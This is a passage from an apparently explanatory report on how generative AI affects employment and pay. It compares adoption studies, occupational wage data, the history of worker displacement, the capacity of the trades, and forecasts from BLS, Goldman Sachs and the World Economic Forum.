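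About 85 percent of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users took on entirely new tasks, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Adopters were also more likely to change occupation, often into IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Too few people switched to change average earnings. People who switch jobs successfully may differ from those who don't, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

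Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If AI were replacing junior staff directly, the firms using it should have cut back more. Gan describes an American study by Hosseini and Lichtinger that did find this pattern. Using résumés of about 65 million workers, they found that junior employment at firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI fell about 9 percent relative to other firms.

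The two studies measure adoption differently. A firm that recruits AI specialists has probably begun to redesign its work, while a Danish firm that encourages chatbots may have done little more than buy subscriptions. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also miss part of AI's effect, because AI can reduce jobs at firms that don't use it. An accounting firm without AI may need fewer trainees after losing clients to a rival that uses it, or may stop hiring trainees because it expects to need fewer.

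Unemployment data have so far shown little effect from AI. Massenkoff and McCrory's study for Anthropic compares the quarter of American workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30 percent with none. The gap between their unemployment rates has hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT, though the survey is too small to detect differences under about 1 percentage point. Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in an October 2026 analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

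Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that is barely statistically significant. They found no fall for people over 25. Some of the young people not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or returned to study, and so would not count as unemployed.

### Occupations that grew and shrank

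*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Chicago Fed working paper, compares occupations at the top and bottom of a ranking by Microsoft researchers, who scored how well the company's Copilot assistant performs each occupation's work. The top group is mostly writing, sales, clerical and programming jobs, and the bottom group is mostly manual and machine-operating jobs. The paper reports that the top group gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. Its yearly figures also allow a comparison starting in 2022, just before chatbots spread.

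| | 38 high-scoring occupations | 35 low-scoring occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 2019–24 | +4% | −1% |
| Employment, 2022–24 | about +2% | +6% |
| Average pay, 2019–24 | +22% | +25% |
| Average pay, 2022–24 | +7% | +21% |

The employment result reverses with a different starting year. Manual jobs had lost about a tenth of their workers by 2021 and were still recovering, so their faster growth after 2022 is weak evidence that AI helped them. Employment in the high group fell slightly in 2024, the last year of the data.

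Single occupations differ much more than the two groups do. These are changes from 2019 to 2024, with pay before inflation:

| Occupation | Employment | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −51% | +22% |
| Switchboard operators | −47% | +28% |
| Proofreaders | −33% | +22% |
| Brokerage clerks | −16% | +23% |
| Technical writers | +9% | +20% |
| Sales representatives for services | +14% | +22% |
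| Roofers' helpers | −42% | +26% |
| Roofers | +5% | +25% |
| Cement masons | +5% | +23% |
| Forklift and industrial truck operators | +28% | +26% |

Telemarketing lost half its jobs, yet its average pay rose about as much as that of service sales representatives, whose numbers grew. Consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over the same years, so most of these raises added little buying power. Technical writing scores almost as high as proofreading on the Copilot measure, but the number of technical writers grew while the number of proofreaders fell by a third. The number of market research analysts, another highly exposed group, grew by 27 percent.

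Broady and colleagues group occupations by risk of automation and give each one equal weight, so a single occupation can shift a group's average. Employment in the highest-risk group fell by 3 percent on average, but it would have fallen by 6 percent without fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131 percent.

In the payroll data, employment of young workers fell substantially in occupations including software development and customer support. Base pay for software developers aged 22 to 25 rose somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT appeared, though the difference has since narrowed. The faster rise may only mean that firms hired fewer low-paid beginners.

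### Has pay for physical work pulled ahead?

In the Chicago figures, pay in the low-scoring physical occupations rose only about 3 percentage points more than in the high-scoring ones between 2019 and 2024. The gap was wider between 2022 and 2024, when pay in the low-scoring group rose about 12 percent more, but much of that was catching up. From 2019 to 2022, the low-scoring group had gained only about 4 percent, against 13 percent for the high-scoring group. Almost all of the later difference arose in 2023, when average pay in the low-scoring group jumped by 13 percent after falling slightly the year before.

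The underlying statistics are also poorly suited to yearly comparisons. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its estimates for each occupation on three years of employer surveys, so a change in pay can take several years to show up fully. Average pay also changes when the mix of workers changes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) is a better test because it holds the mix of jobs fixed. The table compounds the index's quarterly changes in wages and benefits for private-industry workers, without adjusting for inflation.

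| Private-industry workers | Year to September 2025 | Year to September 2026 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and professional | +3.5% | +3.6% | +7.3% |
| Sales and office | +3.8% | +2.7% | +6.6% |
| All workers | +3.5% | +3.3% | +7.0% |

The first two rows together make up the knowledge occupations. Under any reasonable weighting, their combined pay grew about 7 percent over the two years to September 2026, the same as pay for all workers. Pay for everyone else must therefore also have grown about 7 percent, so pay for physical work did not grow measurably faster than pay for knowledge work.

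In the second year, pay for sales and office jobs grew about 1 percentage point more slowly than pay for managers and professionals. This is consistent with most of the occupation-level projections, in which clerical work does worst. But pay grew most slowly for sales workers, at about 2 percent, and their commissions rise and fall with business conditions, so the gap may partly reflect those conditions rather than AI.

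Construction has done better, with hourly pay rising 4.3 percent in the year to September 2026, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). That was a slight increase after inflation. Wages across private industry rose 3.1 percent on the official index, a fall of 0.6 percent after inflation. The two pay figures come from different surveys, so the 1.2-point gap between them is approximate.

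Edlich and Slok (2026) find a larger effect in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the asset manager Apollo. They compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimate that real pay growth in occupations with heavy Claude use was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, with no effect on employment. They put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Top earners had no significant loss, while exposed service workers lost 24 percent, the opposite of the pattern most projections would suggest.

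A loss of 24 percent in about two years would be extraordinary for workers who still have jobs, which suggests that the comparison reflects something else. Low-paid workers received unusually large raises after the pandemic, which would make an exposed low-paid occupation compare poorly with its peers. In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find much smaller differences. People of all ages who stayed with the same employer received slightly smaller raises in exposed jobs, and starting pay for young recruits had no clear link with exposure. The data exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, so a squeeze on those would not appear.

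### Data centres, immigration and the business cycle

Even if AI is raising construction pay, that would not confirm the models. In the models, pay for physical work rises because AI has made the economy much richer, but data centres raise demand for electricians and builders before that happens.

Cooks, cleaners, guards and care aides do physical work that data centres don't need. Wages in service occupations, which include these jobs, rose 3.3 percent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to FRED's *Employment Cost Index* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's database. Wages for all private workers rose 3.4 percent in FRED's matching series. If AI were already raising pay for physical work in general, service wages should have risen faster than average too.

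Immigration policy may also have contributed to the rise in construction pay. Builders employ many immigrants, so tighter rules would leave fewer people to hire and raise pay even if demand for workers stayed the same. The contractors' association reports a sharp drop in the number of jobseekers with construction experience and an industry unemployment rate of only 3.5 percent. A shortage of workers alone would usually reduce employment, but construction employment grew by 1.3 percent over the year, so demand must have risen too. These figures don't show how much of the pay increase came from each cause.

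Companies can also cut office jobs to pay for AI, even if AI does none of the work. Broady and colleagues cite Oracle, which began layoffs in March 2026 that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees while it spent more on data centres. Payroll records don't show whether a job was cut to pay for a data centre or because AI took over the work.

The business cycle mainly complicates the evidence on young people. Since 2022, American employers have hired and dismissed fewer people in both exposed and less exposed jobs. Such a freeze protects people who already have jobs but shuts out newcomers. It could hurt young workers more in exposed occupations, where many people first look for a job after college, at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that the freeze is not the whole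 explanation.

### Why the labour share is both 53 and 60 percent

Brown reported a record low labor share of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026, while the figure in Korinek and colleagues' model of the same economy is 60 percent. Brown's figure matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly series for the nonfarm business sector, which excludes government, charities, farms and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. The series divides pay by the sector's total output, including the part that only replaces worn-out equipment and the part that goes to the government in sales taxes.

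Economic models usually divide all income between workers and owners of capital, so economists have to decide how to treat items that don't clearly belong to either. An example economy that produces $100, with rounded amounts close to American proportions, illustrates how much this choice matters.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | $52 |
| Income of the self-employed | $7 |
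| Profits, rent and interest | $18 |
| Replacement of worn-out equipment | $16 |
| Sales and other taxes on production | $7 |

Employees' pay is 52 percent of output. A self-employed plumber's income is also mostly payment for work, so a modeller might count two-thirds of the second row as labour income, which raises the total to nearly $57 of every $100 of output. Taxes on production go to neither workers nor owners. Excluding them leaves $93, of which labour's share is 61 percent.

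The official labour share of 53 percent is not comparable with the model's results. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that the share had already fallen below the 56 percent that the substantial scenario reaches in 2030. The official figure is better compared with earlier values in the same series, which has been falling since the early 2000s, long before chatbots.

Korinek and colleagues multiply the savings from AI by labour's share of costs, so starting from a 53 percent share would reduce the direct productivity gain in every scenario by about an eighth.

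### What these comparisons can reveal about 2030

None of these findings rules out any of the three scenarios for 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people did about 1.4 percent of all work with AI. At their lowest figure for the gain per task, that saves roughly 0.4 percent of the economy's labour. Employment surveys and pay indexes could not distinguish a change that small from ordinary fluctuations, so the Danish result is what we would expect for 2024 even under the extreme scenario.

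Pay data may remain uninformative for years. In the modest and substantial scenarios, knowledge workers' pay in 2030 is within half a percent of its no-AI path, so a study as precise as Humlum and Vestergaard's would find no effect on their average pay in either case. Unemployment would distinguish the scenarios better. Among knowledge workers, it stays at 2.9 percent in the modest scenario and reaches 4.5 percent in the substantial one, and Massenkoff and McCrory's method could probably detect a difference of that size.

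All the comparisons between exposed and unexposed workers also miss effects that AI has on both groups equally, because they measure only the difference between the groups. If AI made everyone 5 percent richer, or if office layoffs reduced spending and cooks and drivers lost their jobs as well, the gap might not change. The Employment Cost Index would record the change in everyone's pay but would not show whether AI caused it.

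The scenarios do not capture the decline in young people's employment because Korinek and colleagues' model does not distinguish workers by age. The decline could be an early stage of a wider loss of knowledge jobs, or it could stay confined to beginners. Gan argues that if people learn to judge work by first doing it, hiring fewer juniors today means having fewer experienced reviewers years later. Employment data for 2030 would show little of that shortage, because most people who missed a first job in 2024 would still be under 30.

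## What past displacement shows about changing occupation

AI has not yet displaced enough office workers for economists to measure how quickly they find new work or what that work pays. Projections rely instead on records of ordinary job changes and earlier mass layoffs.

### How often people leave office work for other jobs

The Current Population Survey, the US household survey behind the official unemployment rate, interviews many of the same people in consecutive months, so economists can see which jobs unemployed people take next. Korinek and colleagues tabulated these moves for 2010 to 2019, after removing apparent occupation changes caused by coding errors. Among people who had lost or left a knowledge job and then found work, 19 percent took a job outside knowledge work. Among unemployed people from other occupations who found work, 11 percent took a knowledge job.

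Their model needs a single number for the disadvantage people face when they look for work outside their own group. The raw rates don't give it directly, because people also cross more often when the other side is hiring more. The calculation removes the effect of hiring:

1. *Turn the rates into odds.* For every 81 knowledge workers who stayed, 19 crossed, which gives odds of 0.23. In the other direction, 11 crossed for every 89 who stayed, or 0.12.
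2. *Split each figure into two parts.* The odds equal the search disadvantage multiplied by how fast the other group hires compared with the worker's own group. That hiring ratio for knowledge workers is the inverse of the ratio for everyone else.
3. *Multiply the two odds.* The hiring ratios cancel, leaving the disadvantage squared. The product is 0.029, and its square root is 0.17.

The method assumes that crossing is equally hard in both directions, so the whole difference between 19 and 11 percent comes from hiring. Under that assumption, the figures imply that the other occupations hired about 1.4 times as many people per jobseeker. If it is harder for an accountant to become an electrician than for a warehouse worker to become an office clerk, 0.17 is too high for the accountant.

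There are stronger reasons to think that 0.17 overstates mobility in a mass displacement. Sales and office workers, who crossed 28 percent of the time, pull up the average for the whole knowledge group. Korinek and colleagues put the figure at about 0.09 for managers and professionals alone, who crossed 10 percent of the time. The same arithmetic gives nearly 0.3 for sales and office workers. Much of the crossing in the data may therefore come from cashiers taking warehouse jobs.

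The rates also come from years when few people were trying to change occupation at once. If thousands of analysts in one city were laid off, they would compete with each other for jobs that employers outside office work had not yet created, which is partly why the harsher scenarios use lower rates. The rates cover only people who found a job, so they leave out anyone who gave up looking.

### What a lost job costs

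The best-known study of laid-off workers' pay is *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993). It followed Pennsylvania workers with at least six years at the same firm, using earnings their employers reported to the state from 1974 to 1986. It counted workers as displaced if they left a firm that had shrunk by 30 percent or more, and compared them with workers who kept their jobs. The table covers workers displaced in the last quarter of 1981.

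| Average earnings in 1987 dollars | 1974–79 (per year) | 1982 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | 21,868 | 15,669 | 19,759 |
| Workers who kept their jobs | 24,672 | 24,748 | 27,767 |
| Gap | 2,804 | 9,079 | 8,008 |
| Increase in the gap since 1974–79 | | 6,275 | 5,203 |

Displaced workers earned only about $2,100 less in 1986 than they had in the 1970s. Their full loss was $5,200, or about 24 percent of their old pay, because they also missed the raises that other workers received. The full loss is the same kind of measure as "percent below the no-AI path".

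Across everyone in the study, the earnings loss five years after the layoff was about 25 percent. That is probably too low, because Jacobson and colleagues dropped the quarter of laid-off workers who never appeared in the state's records again. Some had moved away, but others had no work, and counting them all as having no earnings would have raised the loss by about 15 percentage points. Their journal article on the same subject, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, reports that losses depended only slightly on age and sex and more on the local labour market and the worker's former industry.

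Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records to compare layoffs in good and bad economic times. They studied men aged 50 or younger with at least three years at a firm of 50 or more people, and measured the laid-off men's losses relative to similar men who kept their jobs.

| | Laid off in an expansion | Laid off in a recession |
|---|---|---|
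| Loss in the first year | 25% | 39% |
| Loss 10 to 20 years later | about 10% | 15–20% |

These men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay over 20 years if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent, with later losses discounted at 5 percent a year. For someone who earned $60,000, that is $84,000 or $168,000. Unemployment is well above 8 percent in the extreme scenario, so its displaced workers would probably lose at least 2.8 years' pay.

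These figures describe people who lost long-held jobs in large layoffs. Employers laid off about 9 million Americans a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, job losses cause little hardship. Most workers who do lose a lot find another job, but at lower pay or with fewer hours.

Economists' job-search models fail to reproduce most of the earnings that displaced workers lose. Davis and von Wachter tested several, and the closest produced less than a quarter of the loss in the data. In Korinek and colleagues' model, which is of the same type, people who change group get full pay at once, so it also understates their losses.

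Displaced workers who change occupation lose the most. In *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (2022), Huckfeldt argues that this gets worse in a slump because employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards, so more of the people who lose skilled jobs have to take less skilled ones. Studies of job advertisements support this explanation. But staying in the same line of work only partly protects workers, since Jacobson and colleagues found large losses even among those who got new jobs in their old industry.

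About three-quarters of the displaced Pennsylvanians came from manufacturing. Earnings losses were especially large in its heavily unionised parts, where the old jobs may have paid more than similar work elsewhere. Office workers seldom have a union premium to lose, so this part of the loss may not apply to them.

### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

In the early 1900s, switchboard operators connected telephone calls by hand. In 1920, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operator was among the most common jobs for young women. Between 1920 and 1940, the company replaced operators with dial equipment in more than half of the US telephone network, one city at a time.

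Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched to dial telephone service with similar cities that had not. They focused on about 2,800 places with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow women from one census to the next, even if they had married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with other working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, the operators in cities that switched were:

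- 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, which cut the usual rate of staying in the job by about a third
- 7 points less likely to be working at all, if they had been over 25 at the start
- 11 points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, if they were still working
- in occupations that paid about 5 percent less, if they were still working.

A small government survey from the time found a similar pattern. Of 78 operators who had lost their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 were working elsewhere, many of them for lower pay and after a period of unemployment.

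The next generation did much better. In cities that switched, the share of young women with a job did not fall. Of every 100 who worked, about 1.5 fewer were operators, 0.5 more were typists or secretaries, and 0.8 more were waitresses. Their occupations paid about 1 percent less on average. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as evidence that employers found new uses for the available workers.

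This evidence about new work is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The switch to dial telephones eliminated less than 2 percent of young women's jobs in a city, and AT&T spread it over decades. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, waited until 1939. Operators' closest alternatives were clerical jobs, which were growing, whereas AI tends to affect related jobs at the same time. Feigenbaum and Gross also found that job losses outweighed new work in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

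### Factory towns and Chinese imports

American imports from China grew rapidly in the 2000s and levelled off in 2010. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared areas of the United States that faced more competition from these imports with areas that faced less. They estimate that the competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, which was 55 percent of the change over that period. In 2019, nine years after imports levelled off, total employment rates and income per person were still lower in the areas that had faced the most competition.

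People generally did not leave these areas for places with more jobs, as Bertrand (2021) notes in a published comment on the study. Many economists had expected them to leave.

Later research followed individual workers as well as places. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of jobs in affected areas more than recovered after 2010, but almost all the recovery came from young adults and from immigrants taking their first American jobs. Former factory workers seldom moved into the growing industries. Most stayed in the workforce and in the same area, and their earnings never fully recovered. According to NBER's research summary, *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, employment of US-born white and Black workers mostly fell until the late 2010s, even as total employment recovered.

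A critique from AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that these studies compare some areas with others, so they can't show the effect of Chinese imports on the whole country. If cheaper goods created jobs everywhere, for example, the comparison would miss those jobs. This limitation matters less for the finding that workers who lost factory jobs did not fully recover.

In both episodes, employment adjusted mainly through newcomers choosing different work, which limits how fast it can fall without layoffs. If working lives last about 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so a group of occupations could shrink by about that much annually without layoffs if employers hired no beginners. Knowledge employment shrinks by about 1 percent a year in the substantial scenario, so employers could manage most of the fall by hiring fewer young people. In the extreme scenario it shrinks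 by 6 or 7 percent a year, and most of the people affected would be displaced from jobs they already held, like the older operators and the factory workers.

### How many people the trades could take

About 100 million Americans have knowledge jobs. The substantial scenario would remove about 4 million of these jobs, and the extreme scenario more than 20 million. The table gives rounded 2024 Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for some occupations people often suggest as alternatives.

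| Occupation | Workers | Median pay | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 0.8 million | $62,000 | Apprenticeship of 4 to 5 years, licence in most states |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 0.5 million | $63,000 | Apprenticeship of 4 to 5 years, licence in most states |
| Heating and cooling technicians | 0.4 million | $60,000 | Trade school or apprenticeship, federal certificate to handle refrigerants |
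| Carpenters | 1.0 million | $59,000 | Apprenticeship or learning on the job |
| Construction labourers and helpers | 1.6 million | $46,000 | Short training on the job |
| Heavy truck drivers | 2.2 million | $57,000 | Commercial licence, after weeks or months of training |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 million | $35,000 | Short training |

The first four occupations employ about 2.7 million people. If they grew by 13 percent by 2030, the growth rate for the other occupations as a whole in the extreme scenario, they would take in about 350,000 people. That is fewer than 2 for every 100 knowledge jobs lost.

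Training takes too long to change this by 2030. An accountant who began an electrical apprenticeship in early 2027 would qualify in 2031 or 2032. Apprentices do useful work while they learn, but experienced electricians have to supervise them, which limits how many a firm can take on. The Anthropic model represents this limit only through how fast employers advertise jobs. A care agency might keep up with the extreme scenario's pace, but a plumbing firm probably could not.

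Most displaced office workers would therefore have to move into jobs with short training, such as driving, care, warehouse work and food service. An office worker on $60,000 who became a home care aide at the median wage would earn over 40 percent less. Care aides' pay could rise, as the model projects for physical work in general, but a one-third increase would bring it only to about $47,000. Few newcomers would be able to qualify for licensed trades, so electricians' pay could rise more than the average for their group, while care and delivery jobs absorbed most of the extra workers.

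Changing occupation is harder for older workers. They have larger immediate losses after a layoff, according to Davis and von Wachter, and fewer years left to earn back the cost of retraining. Some could not do heavy physical work.

### The estimate that 47 percent of jobs were at risk

In the most famous earlier projection of this kind, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation.

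In "The Future of Employment", Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels and nine O*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations was automatable. Their figure of 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70 percent.

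Frey and Osborne estimated only what computers might become technically able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. They said they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate, and they left out new jobs and the growth of existing ones. Press reports often presented their estimate as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. US employment has since risen by about 20 million, which contradicts the press reports but not the paper.

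The probabilities for single occupations are a better test. The table compares some of them with the Chicago Fed's employment figures for 2019 to 2024.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
| Brokerage clerks | 98% | −16% |
| Forklift and industrial truck operators | 93% | +28% |
| Roofers | 90% | +5% |
| Technical writers | 89% | +9% |

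The probabilities fit the clerical and telephone jobs best. For forklift operators and roofers, the estimate of what machines would be able to do was probably wrong, since robots still can't work on most roofs. Five occupations are too few to judge the whole list, and the forecast's "decade or two" runs until 2033.

Another weakness was that Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD in 2016, using survey data on individual workers' tasks. They estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk, because people with the same job title often do quite different tasks, including some that are hard to automate.

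The 2013 list also gave developers of application software a probability of automation of about 4 percent, among the lowest for any large occupation. Most AI exposure rankings now place programming near the top and roofing near the bottom. A displaced office worker who used the list in 2013 to choose a safe new career might well have retrained as a programmer.

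## Forecasts by agencies, institutions, economists and the public

Every year the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations, and American students and career advisers use these projections. Banks, business organisations, survey researchers and the heads of AI companies have also published estimates. The forecasts range from slow growth in total employment to 20 percent unemployment, and much of the difference comes from what each group set out to estimate.

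### The official American projections

BLS makes its projections in six linked steps. It projects the size of the labour force, then the output of the whole economy, then which goods and services buyers will purchase. It then projects each industry's output, the number of workers each industry needs, and the mix of occupations within each industry.

BLS accounts for AI mainly in the last step, when it projects each occupation's share of an industry's staff. In an invented example, insurers employ 1,000 people, 120 of them claims handlers. If BLS expects the industry to grow by 5 percent and claims handlers to shrink from 12 to 11 percent of its staff, it projects 1,050 × 0.11, or about 116 handlers, a fall of almost 4 percent.

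In its slides on generative AI, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it uses exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, to pick occupations for closer study. Its staff then read research and interview experts. According to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, they adjust a projection only where they find convincing evidence of a change. Most of the changes they expect from AI are in computing, the arts and media, business and office administration, and law.

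Two assumptions keep the effects projected by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) small. BLS assumes full employment in the final year, so its method cannot project a rise in unemployment, and it assumes that productivity will grow as it has in the past. According to its *Employment Projections* (2026), if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, output would rise but the employment figures would not change. Unequal gains would change the figures, but BLS has no data for estimating such gains. BLS says its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before.

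In its newest projections, from August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by 3.5 percent from 2025 to 2035, compared with 10.9 percent in the previous decade. The table draws on the agency's *Occupations with the largest job declines* and its profiles of *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* and *Electricians*.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 | Change in jobs |
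|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | +10% | +174,700 |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | −5.3% | −141,800 |
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | −6.0% | −156,200 |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1,532,400 | −5.6% | −85,600 |
| Claims adjusters and examiners | 376,100 | −5.5% | −20,600 |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | −25.5% | −33,600 |
| Electricians | 821,000 | +9% | +75,900 |

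Among other physical jobs, BLS projects growth of 6 percent for the construction trades as a whole and 36.5 percent for solar panel installers. The largest single gain is 847,300 additional home health and personal care aides, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). BLS attributes this gain mostly to an ageing population.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects the number of software developers to grow because businesses will want more software, including software for AI. It reasoned similarly about accountants in its previous round of projections, forecasting 5 percent growth from 2024 to 2034 in *Accountants and Auditors* because it expected AI to take over data entry and leave them more time for advice.

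The same round can be roughly compared with the scenarios. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group*, the twelve knowledge groups together grow by 2.3 percent over ten years and the other ten groups by 4.0 percent, so the knowledge share of all jobs falls by less than 1 percent of its starting level. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, that share falls by about half a percent in only three and a half years.

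The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises these projections every year, sometimes by a lot. Its *Occupations with the most job growth* for 2023 to 2033 projected that employment of software developers would grow by 17.9 percent, almost twice the currently projected rate. The projection for electricians also fell, from 10.8 to about 9 percent, so AI does not explain all of the revisions.

In its previous round of projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected the number of customer service representatives to fall by 153,700 over ten years, from 2,814,000 in 2024. Its count for 2025 is already 148,000 below the 2024 figure, though part of that drop may come from changes in the underlying estimates rather than lost jobs. The BLS's *Customer Service Representatives* still projects about 289,500 openings a year, because people keep leaving the occupation.

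The Bureau of Labor Statistics now also places every occupation in one of four classes of AI exposure, from low to very high, by combining five existing indices. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns against treating a class as a forecast of employment or wages. Three of the five indices reflect AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier.

The BLS projections are a reasonable guide to what would happen if AI spread like earlier office technology. They give little information about the effects of faster adoption, because BLS assumes it will not happen.

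### From exposed tasks to displaced workers at Goldman Sachs

In 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI could displace about 7 percent of American workers. They reached the figure in four steps:

1. *Choose the activities AI can do.* They took 39 kinds of work activity from O*NET and judged that generative AI could perform 13 of them, up to a medium level of difficulty.
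2. *Score each occupation.* They calculated the share of its work that those activities make up, giving more weight to important and difficult work. They assumed that AI could not automate jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labour. The average across the economy was about 25 percent, with 46 percent in office support and 6 percent in construction.
3. *Sort the occupations.* If AI could do less than 10 percent of the work, they treated the occupation as unaffected. From 10 to 49 percent, they assumed AI would help the workers. At 50 percent or more, they assumed it would replace them.
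4. *Add up the workers.* About 30 percent of workers were in unaffected occupations, 63 percent were in occupations where AI would help, and 7 percent were in occupations where it would replace them.

The result depends mostly on the cut-off in the third step. The estimate assumes that an occupation with 49 percent exposure keeps all its workers and one with 51 percent loses them all. If AI displaced workers in proportion to the work it could do, the same scores would imply that about 25 percent of workers are displaced. Briggs and Kodnani had no data to show which rule was more accurate, because generative AI had displaced hardly any workers by then.

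The 7 percent is also a gross figure. The two economists expected most displaced workers to find other jobs, many in new occupations. They assumed the displacement would happen over about ten years of wide adoption. In 2025 the bank's economists kept a central estimate of 6 to 7 percent, with a range of 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. They expected unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point during the transition.

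Goldman Sachs advises investors and raises money for technology companies, so it stands to gain from its clients' enthusiasm for AI. Its forecast of about 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year is probably more open to that influence than its job displacement figure.

### The World Economic Forum's scenarios and its survey of executives

The World Economic Forum, whose members are mostly large companies, describes four scenarios for 2030 in *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026). The scenarios combine two speeds of AI progress with two levels of skill among workers.

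| | Many workers have AI skills | Few workers have AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves exponentially | *Supercharged Progress*: productivity soars, many jobs vanish, and new occupations grow fast enough to contain part of the displacement | *The Age of Displacement*: companies automate faster than workers can retrain, and unemployment spikes |
| AI improves gradually | *Co-Pilot Economy*: people work alongside AI, with little mass automation | *Stalled Progress*: gains go to a few firms and regions, and mostly routine jobs disappear |

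The Forum assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. It uses arrows, which it calls illustrative, to show the likely direction of unemployment, productivity and pay gaps. Its staff drew up the scenarios with corporate strategy officers and other experts, so the scenarios are better read as prompts for company planning than as estimates.

The Forum's scenarios are still useful on pay for physical work, because the Forum's reasoning differs from that of Korinek and colleagues. In Supercharged Progress, pay in care and hospitality slowly falls as more people compete for those jobs. In Stalled Progress, where AI improves slowly, the value of skilled trades and manual work rises. In the Anthropic model, physical workers gain most when AI improves fastest, because few office workers manage to move into physical jobs. The Forum assumes that displaced workers do move into them.

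The scenarios also make training look like the main safeguard, which suits companies that would rather retrain staff than pay higher taxes. AI skills are less useful to a claims handler whose employer has automated the whole process than to someone who still has a job that uses AI.

The Forum also surveyed more than 10,000 executives around the world in 2024. About 54 percent expected AI to displace many jobs, 24 percent expected it to create many, 45 percent expected higher profit margins, and 12 percent expected higher wages. The survey mainly measures sentiment, because the executives were describing the economy in general and did not estimate how many jobs would be affected. Employers do, however, have some knowledge of their own plans for wages and profits.

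### What German tax firms plan to do

A survey experiment in Germany gives better evidence of employers' plans because the researchers asked firms about their own staff. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, invited all the country's licensed tax advisers to take part between November 2024 and April 2025. They first asked what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations computers could perform. They then showed some randomly chosen firms a government research institute's estimates: 100 percent for tax clerks, 80 percent for certified tax assistants, 62 percent for tax advisers and 57 percent for auditors.

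The firms had guessed much lower. Those that saw the estimates raised their guesses, especially for clerks and assistants, but did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people. The researchers also found no change in job advertisements on Germany's largest vacancy site. Firms that already used AI regularly planned fewer dismissals and less hiring, which resembles the adjustment in American payroll data.

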